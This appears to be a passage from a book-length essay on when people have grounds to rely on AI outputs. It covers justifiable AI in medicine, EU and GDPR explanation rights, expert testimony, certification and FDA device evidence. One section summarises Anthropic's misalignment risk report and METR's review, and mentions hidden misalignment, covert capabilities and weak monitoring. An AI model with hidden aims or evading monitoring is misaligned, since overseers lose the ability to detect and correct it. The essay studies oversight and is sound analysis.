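5. They agree that her reply defeats the argument for palliative care, and she has chemotherapy.

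The second program doesn't try to describe how the first one reached its recommendation. Muralidharan and colleagues take the idea partly from software that describes why a photographed bird is a western grebe, whether or not the classifier relied on the features mentioned. They think a faithful explanation could do harm. Suppose LIME shows Hal that the program recommended palliative care for him largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. He may then reject advice that was good for him. An argument that mentioned nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite would help him more, because he loves food and wouldn't want to spend his last months unable to enjoy it.

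The third step is more important than it looks, because the argument in their example can't be right. Without chemotherapy, Alice would die within six months, so another six months would more than double the time she has left. Palliative care could then give her more QALYs only if chemotherapy cut her average quality of life by more than half, which is not a moderate reduction. Either the recommendation is wrong, or the suffering is worse than described and Alice has agreed to something much worse than she expected. Bob could discover this with a short calculation, but the argument sounds so reasonable that he might not think to do one. Alice also needs to know her chance of being alive in six months, which she can't learn from an average survival time or a number of QALYs.

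### A forecast of death and a place in the queue

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) considers two cases where the patient may have no treatment to choose. In the first, a neural network predicts when individual patients will die. The case is loosely based on a Stanford University program that uses health records to identify patients likely to die within three to twelve months, so that doctors can consider palliative care. A main question is whether to tell patients the prediction at all, since it may disrupt what remains of their lives. Explaining how the network made its prediction would not make the news easier to bear.

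In the second case, a program allocates donated organs. Tom needs a kidney and wants to know why he is so low in the queue. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. A man who gives blood only to find out whether he has an infection has a motivating reason but no good normative one, because his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk. They think Tom is entitled to normative reasons. These might include how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how long he would live with it compared with other patients. The reasons might also include constraints that apply whatever the benefits, such as a rule that race must play no part.

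Babic and colleagues illustrate an unjustifiable result with a queue of 100 people waiting for organs. The first 50 are white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 are healthy black patients in their twenties. Tom, who is black, is 57th. They consider whether a hospital could defend even this queue by saying that it had drawn lots, but they doubt that a lottery is a proper way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances. A simpler objection is that a fair lottery would put all the white patients first less than once in a trillion trillion draws, so Tom should conclude that the hospital is mistaken or lying. A moral defence of a decision usually depends on factual claims, and the person affected needs grounds for believing those too.

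Babic and colleagues argue that transparency is not enough for trust. They give the example of an organ program that is open and fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. People who learned how it worked would trust it less. The example shows that knowing how a program works doesn't make it fair, but it also counts against the view that transparency has little value, since the drivers can object only because they can see the rule.

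Not every automated decision needs a justification. Babic and colleagues see no point in justifying each prediction of a share-trading program, but think that people who lose out when a hospital distributes scarce care may have a right to a justification. For decisions in between, people could apply for one, much as they might appeal a judgment. Having to give reasons restrains those with power and makes them stop and think. Giving reasons can also show respect to someone whose request they refuse.

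The two papers, both co-authored by Savulescu, differ on who should supply the reasons. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating justifications, because data about what people prefer can't settle what is right. They point out that slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. Justifiable AI partly avoids this objection, since Alice decides whether the argument is good. But when a program ranks 100 people who want the same kidneys, nobody is in Alice's position, so someone has to decide between their claims and defend the decision to those who lose.

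### Arguing with a decision

Smart and colleagues argued in 2020, before either paper, that reliability can't supply moral justification. They accepted that a reliable process can justify believing a program's output, but argued that decisions with serious consequences for people must also be open to challenge and have someone who answers for them. A prisoner's high COMPAS score may correctly reflect how often people like him are arrested again, but he can't tell the program about circumstances that make his case different. Smart and colleagues therefore want a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the program, in which people can hear his objections and change the decision. A reliabilist can agree with all of this. The hearing might even make the decisions more accurate, but Smart and colleagues think the prisoner should have one whether or not it does.

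Some defenders of justifiability went further in 2026 and argued that it makes transparency unnecessary, even for challenging and trusting decisions. In their view, a decision is open to criticism only if it fails the right standard. A patient can object to a recommendation of palliative care if it isn't best for him, but not merely because the program relied partly on his ethnicity. They also think that a doctor can take responsibility for a recommendation only if she understands why it is right. And they expect reasons to reveal errors, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a false claim or a bad inference, which an expert may notice.

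Regulators may find this attractive because many programs can't be explained well. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws lessons from Singapore, recommends telling developers that if a tool is not explainable, regulators may assess whether it is justifiable.

The reasons given to one person can hide unequal treatment, as one of these defenders' own examples shows. A bank's program rejects black applicants with credit scores below 720, but white applicants only if their scores are below 660. The bank tells a black applicant with a score of 680 that his score was too low. Either threshold would be reasonable, so as far as he can tell, he has no cause for complaint. The defenders propose auditing the stated reasons for consistency, and an auditor with all the letters would soon notice the two thresholds. But the applicant has only his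 own letter, so he can challenge the decision effectively only if somebody else has access to the records and checks them.

### Reasons that played no part in the decision

The main objection to this is that a persuasive argument may have nothing to do with how the output arose. A language model can write a good case for almost anything, including a mistake. Its arguments should reassure a reader only to the extent that they are convincing more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a program is right 80% of the time, and readers are convinced by 95% of the arguments for its right answers and 90% of those for its wrong ones. A convincing argument then raises the probability that an answer is right only from 80% to 81%. If readers are instead convinced by 30% of the arguments for wrong answers, the probability rises to 93%.

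The experiments on explanations suggest that people are often closer to the first situation. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they didn't. Nobody has built the Justifiable AI that Muralidharan and colleagues describe, but it might do better because its arguments would concern values as well as facts, and patients know their own values better than a radiologist knows an unfamiliar scan.

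Defenders of justifiability compare a program that is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons with one that is right 80% of the time and does. They say that when the two disagree, a user should follow the second if its reasons show that the first has made a mistake. That is true, but the reasons would have to be very good. If there are only two possible answers and the programs err independently, the first is about 25 times as likely as the second to be right when they disagree (0.99 × 0.20 against 0.01 × 0.80). The user should therefore prefer the second only if its argument is at least 25 times as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one.

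Babic and colleagues reply to the objection with a comparison from law. An American appeals court usually examines the reasons the trial judge gave and doesn't ask what really moved him, since judges may not know this themselves. But Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter. Their description of appeals suggests that this is because the higher court normally accepts the trial judge's findings of fact, and so depends on him for whatever it doesn't check. If he took money, his findings are suspect however well he argued from them. A patient likewise depends on a program for any estimate that neither he nor his doctor can check.

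Muralidharan and colleagues consider a patient who feels alienated on learning that a program's good recommendation rested on bad reasons. They reply that it would be irrational to reject the recommendation because of this. A Kantian and a utilitarian may each think that the other opposes slavery for the wrong reasons, but this gives neither a reason to support slavery. They add that doctors may withhold irrelevant information that could distract a patient.

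This reply works when the patient and doctor can check the whole argument themselves. The program has then only suggested the argument, and where the argument came from matters no more than it does for a mathematical proof that experts have checked. But the argument for palliative care includes forecasts of survival and suffering, which may come from the program that relied on badminton. If they do, Hal has an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt the forecasts on which the argument rests. He might want to dispute that the information is irrelevant, so his doctor shouldn't withhold it on that assumption.

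### Telling people which norms guide a system

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, avoid some of these problems by asking institutions to tell people which goals and values guided the decision to use a system. They explicitly distinguish these reasons from arguments that a program generates for single outputs. People chose the goals, so someone can state them truthfully even if the system is opaque.

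Kolářová and Schmude's example is a program that the Austrian employment agency AMS planned to use. It would have rated jobseekers' chances of finding work so that counsellors could decide what support to offer, but legal proceedings halted its introduction in 2020. Kolářová and Schmude designed two information sheets for the program. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm a jobseeker, and the other lists the ethical principles that the agency said it had followed. They suggest another sheet on whether the system met those principles in practice.

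A jobseeker could use these sheets to decide what to dispute. If she thinks the agency should help those with the poorest prospects first, she objects to the policy and might take her complaint to a politician or a campaign group. If she accepts the policy but thinks the program rated her wrongly, she needs a review of her own case. Knowing the policy may also make an unwelcome result easier to accept. Kolářová and Schmude cite a 2019 project in which people affected by a food donation program helped decide how much weight it should give to income, travel time and access to food. Taking part made them more willing to accept decisions that sent donations elsewhere.

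Greater acceptance is a benefit only if the system follows the stated values. Kolářová and Schmude acknowledge that an institution could tailor its justifications to please people while the system discriminated against them. They therefore also want explanations, as evidence of what the system does. Using both is more sensible than choosing one, but explanations can also mislead, and tests of the system's results would often provide better evidence.

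### What European law gives people

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions that use their personal data. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A customer could not get a mobile phone contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which did not properly explain the result.

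The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company thinks the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

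An argument from Justifiable AI would not meet the "actually applied" standard by itself, because it need not describe what the first program did. The law thus requires some of the transparency that is unnecessary according to the 2026 argument.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, point out that this right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it would apply to a robot judge but not to a human judge who consults a program. It also does not cover the decision of a dermatologist who examines the mole and makes up her own mind. It might cover the decision of one who just repeats the program's answer, since the court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it.

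Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for an explanation, which must describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. But Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with one group of exceptions. The annex includes systems for hiring, education and access to essential services. Software that diagnoses skin cancer normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, rather than because it is listed in Annex III, so the patient with the mole can't rely on Article 86 either. Someone refused public health care on the basis of a program's assessment might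 be able to.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that it left the Act's general starting date unchanged. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the postponed rules are those in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue that until those rules apply, no system is high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86. The argument may fail because Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, but a rejected job applicant might have to go to court to settle the question.

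The rights to explanation in the GDPR and the AI Act mainly give people a way to challenge decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that the CJEU described this as the main purpose of the GDPR right, and that the AI Act similarly presents explanations as a basis for exercising other rights. Neither law makes clear whether the reason for allowing challenges is to correct errors or to treat people with respect, and the reason affects what a good explanation would contain.

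The rights provide few epistemic grounds for accepting a decision. An account of how a company used someone's income and debts doesn't include the error rate of its predictions, so she can't tell how likely her score is to be right. The rights also don't require the company to give moral reasons. It can accurately say that it counted her postcode against her without explaining why that was fair, although she can then raise the question herself.

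They are more useful for finding grounds to reject a decision. Kathryn, whom the NarxCare program wrongly flagged as likely to misuse drugs, lived in the United States and had neither right. If someone had told her that the score depended on the number of prescriptions in her name, she might have realised at once that the program was counting her pets' medicines. She could have done so without understanding the rest of the program, but she would still have needed someone with the power to correct the record.

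## Relying on certifiers and other experts

Kathryn might have recognised her pets' prescriptions, but few people can find the fault in a decision that affects them. The patient with the mole can't count the cancers his clinic has missed or look through the program's training images. He has to rely on someone who has examined the evidence, so he needs good reason to believe that person.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that the layperson may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. A patient who can't interpret the pigment in a mole may still know that the dermatologist spent years learning to do so.

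Some philosophers go further and hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that this right is easily lost. In his example, someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed may believe a voice describing the passing traffic, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The right also doesn't help people choose between two experts who contradict each other, which is the case that interests Goldman most.

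### Two dermatologists who disagree

Suppose the patient's dermatologist, using her program, says that his mole is benign. A dermatologist at another clinic, using a different program, says it is probably a melanoma. The disagreement may be reason enough for a biopsy, but he will have other moles checked and would like to know which doctor to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

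Most of a dermatologist's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a patient without medical training can't judge. But the patient can judge some of her statements, which Goldman calls exoteric. If she says that the mole hasn't changed since last year and he knows it has grown, he has found a false premise without knowing any dermatology. If two dermatologists disagree, he can also take each one's reasons to the other. If one has an answer to every point and the other has none, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against being impressed by quick, smooth answers, because people can learn to give them. The warning applies even more to written arguments from a language model, which can be fluent whether or not the diagnosis is right.

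Credentials are easier to use, because the patient can find out where each doctor trained. But people can be badly wrong about a doctor's qualifications, as Zholia Alemi's patients were. Even a genuine qualification in dermatology may be no evidence of how well a doctor works with a program.

Goldman considers experts' interests one of the more accessible kinds of evidence. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If both groups studied equally good drugs and the nonprofit analyses were always right, then 38 of every 100 drugs deserved criticism, and the companies' analyses criticised only 5 of those 38. Of the 95 drugs the companies' analyses did not criticise, 62 were good, so the absence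 of criticism should raise a reader's confidence in a drug only from 62% to 65%. The real gap may owe less to bias, since companies may mainly pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Still, the patient has good reason to ask whether anyone but the manufacturer has tested the program.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because novices can later check some statements that only experts can assess now. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will be able to tell. Somebody who keeps making such predictions correctly evidently has knowledge that other people lack.

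A patient can check for himself whether an eclipse happened as predicted, but he needs a pathologist, who is another expert, to tell him whether a verdict on a mole was right. He will also hear too few verdicts in his life to estimate anyone's error rate. Goldman notes that a juror choosing between two expert witnesses has a similar problem, because she can't investigate their past cases.

The patient can therefore judge the doctors by their interests, their qualifications and the occasional false premise he can spot. This may help him avoid a bad doctor, but he can't tell from it whether a "benign" verdict is wrong once in 20 cases or once in 200. For that he needs a track record that other people have compiled. Goldman allows for this, since experts who have proved themselves can train others and judge their competence. If a laboratory's warnings about medical software have repeatedly turned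 out to be right, even people who couldn't test a new program themselves have some reason to believe the laboratory's opinion of it.

### What certifiers need to know

Schmidt and Blatt argue that certifiers, which are independent institutions, should assess AI systems and their use against known standards, while other experts monitor the certifiers. Durán and Formanek had included expert knowledge among their sources of reliability, but they concentrated on individual experts. Schmidt and Blatt object that laypeople find it hard to choose a trustworthy expert and that experts vary considerably.

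The patient must now decide which certifier to believe. This is an easier version of the same problem, because there are fewer certifiers than dermatologists, and manufacturers, hospitals and journalists all have reasons to examine certifiers' work. People can also judge a certifier that has approved 200 programs by how many of them hospitals later had to withdraw. Schmidt and Blatt think that most people in liberal democracies are justified in trusting certifiers, since free speech allows critics to expose misconduct. But freedom to criticise is not enough if nobody uses it or if the certifiers' evidence is secret.

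To assess a system, certifiers need the developers' account of it, called the construction model. This describes the system's parts and how they work together, the design choices, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about those problems so far. For the mole program, it might describe one component that crops the photograph and another that classifies the cropped picture. The developers might add that most of their training images showed light skin, that they expect trouble with tattoos, and that the program rejects blurred photographs.

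A certifier who knew none of this could count the program's mistakes on 1,000 photographs. But if somebody had cropped those photographs by hand, the test could not reveal that the cropping component sometimes cuts off the edge of a large mole. A certifier who had the construction model would know to test both components together.

The patient needs somebody competent to have used the construction model, but he doesn't need to read it himself and would probably learn little from it. Schmidt and Blatt don't claim that this is always enough, because in many sensitive uses the system may also have to be explainable.

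Developers write the construction model themselves, so it can't include faults they haven't noticed. If they don't know that their program reacts to rulers, for example, they can't list that as a problem. Certifiers must therefore look for faults that nobody has mentioned, and Schmidt and Blatt suggest that some systems need something like a clinical trial. They acknowledge that certifiers have to balance studying a system's inner workings against gathering outside evidence. For the mole program, a trial should probably take most of the budget, since it can reveal missed cancers whatever their cause.

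Schmidt and Blatt also want certifiers to assess the people who use a system. The rescue robot's radiation map is safe to use only if the officer knows what it leaves out, so a certifier has to examine the training course as well as the software. The officer needs the certificate too, because she can't inspect the work of perhaps hundreds of developers. Developers who know a certifier will look for faults have a reason to fix them first, so certification can improve a system as well as provide evidence about it.

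### Institutional explanations

A certificate may not help a dermatologist decide how much weight to give the program for a particular patient. Theunissen and Browning argue in *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022) that she needs an institutional explanation, which gives the reasons for relying on the program in her own practice. It covers what the designers wanted to achieve, how medical staff influenced the design, which patients and conditions the program suits, and when its next audit is due.

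An explanation of a single output, such as a heat map, might show which parts of one photograph raised the score. An institutional explanation applies to many patients, and it concerns people's decisions as much as the software. For example, a dermatologist may know that the program learned from pictures of skin, much as she did, and that most of those pictures showed light skin. She has some idea of how it works and knows when to be careful, although she has never seen a heat map. Theunissen and Browning point out that doctors would defend their own reliability in much the same way, by describing their training and the cases they know best.

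Theunissen and Browning apply the idea to the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. A typical post-hoc explanation would have correctly identified asthma as the main reason for the low rating, but the doctors would still have been puzzled. No single item in the data represented the intensive treatment that these patients received. One sentence saying that each prediction assumed the usual care would have cleared up the confusion about every asthmatic patient. But somebody had to discover that assumption first, which is why they want engineers and medical staff to test systems together on site.

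They also claim that accuracy figures and post-hoc explanations help users only if they already have good grounds for trusting the institutions behind the system. They compare both to a consent form, which patients sign because they trust medicine but which would not create that trust by itself. This claim seems too strong for accuracy figures. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model, a manager needed to trust only the researchers, not Epic, to learn from their results.

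Institutional explanations and certification are more useful together. A company with a product to sell can describe audits that it never carries out, and a certifier can check whether they happened. The company can then explain to the dermatologist what the certifier's findings mean for her patients.

### From the developer to the patient

Evidence about the mole program typically passes from the developer to a certifier, then to the clinic or hospital, the dermatologist and finally the patient. Alvarado asked how the merits of a testing method or a training course carry over to a particular output. The same question applies to what each party tells the next, because a mistake or omission early in the chain can leave everyone after it with poor grounds for relying on the program.

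The developer must give the certifier all the relevant results, including the bad ones. Suppose a program really catches 80% of melanomas. In a test on 50 melanomas, it has about a 5% chance of catching at least 45, or 90%. If the developer runs five such tests and submits only the best, the chance that the submitted result is 90% or higher rises to about 22%. The certifier could check every figure in the submission and find no error. It can protect itself by running its own test, or by requiring developers to register every test before running it.

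The certifier must also be willing to reject a program. If developers pay for assessments and can choose who does them, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Goldman adds that a bias can affect a whole field. Researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate how well their methods work, and a novice who consults more of them will only hear the same exaggeration.

The hospital must then make sure that the evidence fits its own equipment and patients. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google program for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on well-lit, perfectly centred images. Many images taken in clinics were dark, blurred or off-centre. The program did much worse on these or couldn't read them at all, and it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. The original test may have been conducted honestly, but it didn't include images like those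 the nurses took.

Sometimes there is no independent assessment to pass on. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic program to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody outside the company had tested it. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because the alternatives were hearsay and studies not yet peer-reviewed. Eight months later, doctors knew much more and the virus and the patients had changed, so hospitals that still relied on the program without an independent test no longer had the same excuse.

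The hospital must also tell its staff what the program can't do, and the staff must be able to tell the patient. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them who had been through chemotherapy and had her cancer removed. A program predicted that another round of chemotherapy would make the cancer much less likely to return, and the staff pressed her to agree. They couldn't tell her how engineers had trained the program, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. Good evidence may have existed, but the people relying on the program didn't have it, and she had to weigh their advice against the misery of more treatment. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it suggests a useful test for patients, which is to ask the doctor when somebody last evaluated the program and on whom.

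A good local audit guards against many of these failures, because missed cancers can appear in the clinic's own records even if the developer hid bad test results or the certifier was careless. It is therefore more useful to a patient than another endorsement of the developer's file. But the clinic's first patients are treated before there are local results to audit, so they have to rely on what others report.

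### Two endorsements that count as one

A manager may feel safer if two certifiers have endorsed a program. Suppose that 100 of the 200 programs on the market are good enough, and that one certifier endorses 90% of the good programs and 30% of the bad ones. It endorses 90 good programs and 30 bad ones, so a program with its endorsement has a 75% chance of being good. A second certifier with the same endorsement rates then tests those 120 programs on its own patients. If its mistakes are independent of the first certifier's, it endorses 81 of the good programs and 9 of the bad ones, so a program with both endorsements has a 90% chance of being good.

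Now suppose the second certifier just reads the first one's report and signs it. The two certifiers have still endorsed 90 good programs and 30 bad ones. The chance that an endorsed program is good is still 75%, so the second certificate gives the manager no additional evidence.

Goldman proves the general point with probabilities. Let H mean that the program is good, and let X and Y be the two endorsements. Together they multiply the odds that the program is good by

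[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first fraction is 0.9/0.3, or 3. The second fraction is also 3 if the second certifier works independently, but it is 1 if the second certifier always agrees with the first, or agrees 80% of the time whether or not the first is right. Goldman calls such an endorser a non-discriminating reflector, and even a hundred of them would add no evidence to the first certifier's endorsement.

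Certifiers can depend on each other in this way without communicating. Suppose both analyse the same 2,000 photographs from the manufacturer, which left out the difficult ones. The second certifier might catch an error in the first one's calculations, so its endorsement has some value. Suppose it agrees with 95% of the first certifier's correct endorsements and 80% of the mistaken ones. The second fraction is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and the chance that the program is good rises only from 75% to 78%. The increase is small because most of the bad programs passed the first certification on photographs that were too easy, and the second certifier used the same photographs.

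So the manager should ask whether the certifiers tested the program on different patients. Similarly, if two dermatologists both see the same program's output before examining a mole, its mistake may mislead both. The patient can make the second opinion more valuable by asking that doctor to examine the mole before looking at the output. For the same reason, Goldman denies that we should always believe the larger group of experts. A few experts who reached their conclusion separately may provide better evidence than many who followed a leader.

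### A reviewer who agreed for different reasons

A second expert can contribute even without new data by looking for objections that the first expert missed. In a recent example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that there was little risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. Among other things, it claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm.

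Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this reasoning, which is the most useful part of the review. Limited capabilities may stop being a reason to think the risk is low as soon as Anthropic builds a stronger model.

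The reviewers read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers have to take their word for this. The reviewers relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, so they could find weak arguments but would have had trouble noticing facts that the company had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and the criticism in the review is some evidence that METR doesn't merely reflect the company's opinion. But when the public sees only the reviews that a developer permits, it is in much the same position as a certifier that sees only the best of five tests.

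Wider access doesn't remove the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that something is missing.

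In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has taken part in METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but she doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. If the evidence is public, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She also thinks it is premature to certify safety from this kind of risk, because companies' claims are too vague to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk.

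Certifiers of skin cancer programs have a clearer standard, since a pathologist can usually establish whether a mole was malignant. Publishing their evidence would still help patients, even though they are unlikely to read it, because a rival manufacturer or a sceptical dermatologist might read it and discover, for example, that two certificates were based on the same 2,000 photographs.

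## What regulators, hospitals and courts check

Much of the evidence about AI systems exists only because a regulator, hospital or court asked for it. Each has its own rules for accepting an output. Most of these rules cover only the system, although patients and defendants usually deal with a person who has used it.

### One skin cancer device in the United States

In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light into a skin lesion and uses an algorithm to classify the light that comes back. It is for doctors who are not dermatologists to use on patients aged 40 or over with a lesion that already looks suspicious. The result is either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor", and the doctor weighs it with everything else she knows when deciding whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

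In the manufacturer's main study, the device examined 1,579 lesions, of which 224 were cancers. It flagged about 96% of the cancers, but it cleared only about 21% of the harmless lesions. So roughly 1,290 lesions got "Investigate Further", and one in six of those was cancer. About 290 got "Monitor", and 10 of those were cancers, a risk of 3.4% compared with 14% before the test. A patient who wants his risk below 1% should therefore not treat "Monitor" as permission to forget about the lesion. (Most of the cancers were of kinds that kill far less often than melanoma, so he might accept a higher risk than he would for a melanoma.)

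In a second study, the manufacturer had 108 physicians judge recorded cases with and without the device's results. The share of cancers they would have failed to refer fell from 18% without the results to 9% with them. This is close to the evidence a patient needs under the theory, except that the physicians had no patient in front of them. The FDA authorised the device before there was good evidence for people with dark skin. Melanoma is rare in this group, so the studies included few such cases, and the FDA told the manufacturer to collect more after the device went on sale.

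DermaSensor was the first device of its type, so the FDA had to decide what evidence to demand. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This often requires no new study of patients, so if the evidence for the older device was weak, the evidence for the new one can be weak too.

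*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices. Of these summaries, 56% reported a study of clinical performance and 24% stated that no such study had been done. Fewer than a third of the reported studies gave separate results for men and women. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) found that the summaries for only 6 of 691 devices reported a randomised trial, and that about 95% of the summaries gave no demographic information. Manufacturers may have given the FDA information that is missing from the summaries, which are much shorter than the full files, but patients and managers can read only the summaries.

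### Updates and monitoring after sale

A manufacturer that wants to change its algorithm may need a new authorisation from the FDA. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new authorisation. For a mole classifier, the plan might allow retraining on new photographs as long as the new version detects at least 95% of the melanomas in a fixed test set.

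Requiring somebody to test a new version before anyone uses it deals with one way an AI's track record can go out of date. The test is less good at showing how well doctors will work with the AI. A version that catches more melanomas but raises twice as many false alarms could pass the test and still lead tired doctors to ignore it.

After a device is sold, its manufacturer must report related deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The system works best for failures that people notice, such as a screen that goes blank. If a device misses a melanoma, people may never connect the cancer with the device.

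Recalls are the most visible sign that something went wrong with a device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial. Trials might have caught some faults earlier, but many recalls concern ordinary software errors that a trial of diagnostic accuracy could miss.

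### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts more duties in writing. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, list those in the draft, and the final Act kept them under the same article numbers. A company that sells a high-risk system must

- manage its risks (Article 9) and the quality of its data (Article 10);
- write technical documentation (Article 11) and make the system keep logs (Article 12);
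- give users the information they need to interpret its output (Article 13);
- design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14);
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Before sale, a conformity assessment checks that the system meets these requirements. The instructions must state its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The organisation that uses the system must monitor how it works and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. These people must be able to overrule the system, but the Act doesn't require anybody to measure whether they do so in the right cases.

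The maker of a skin cancer program does not yet have to meet any of these duties. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, European patients depend on the older law on medical devices, which requires a clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale but was not written for retrained algorithms.

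Malgieri and Pasquale thought the draft too weak. They wanted a licensing regime that would make a high-risk system unlawful until its developer had shown a public authority that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They argue, among other things, that banning a product after launch can also do harm. When the Italian data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some people who had come to depend on it were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the ban was right, but that a check before launch would have spared those users.

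Malgieri and Pasquale's complaint about publicity is more relevant to third parties. The draft Act did not require anyone to show the public the reasons for approving a system, and they wanted companies or authorities to publish at least a summary. Under the final Act, the technical documentation still goes to authorities and the instructions to the organisation that uses the system. A hospital manager will therefore receive an accuracy figure that her patients have no right to see. A licensed system would also need later checks, which is why they ask for periodic reviews.

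### What hospitals test

A manager can test a program on her own hospital's patients, and many do. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got them from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

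So in about two hospitals in five, staff were acting on predictions that nobody had compared with what happened to patients there. Hospitals were more likely to test the predictions if they had healthy finances, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. A patient at a small independent hospital may therefore have the weakest grounds for accepting a prediction, even if a teaching hospital uses the same software.

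Testing has probably become more common. A 2025 brief from the federal health IT office, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, reported that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI tested it for accuracy in 2024 and 74% tested it for bias. These shares are 21 and 30 percentage points higher than the year before, increases so large that the two analyses may have counted different things.

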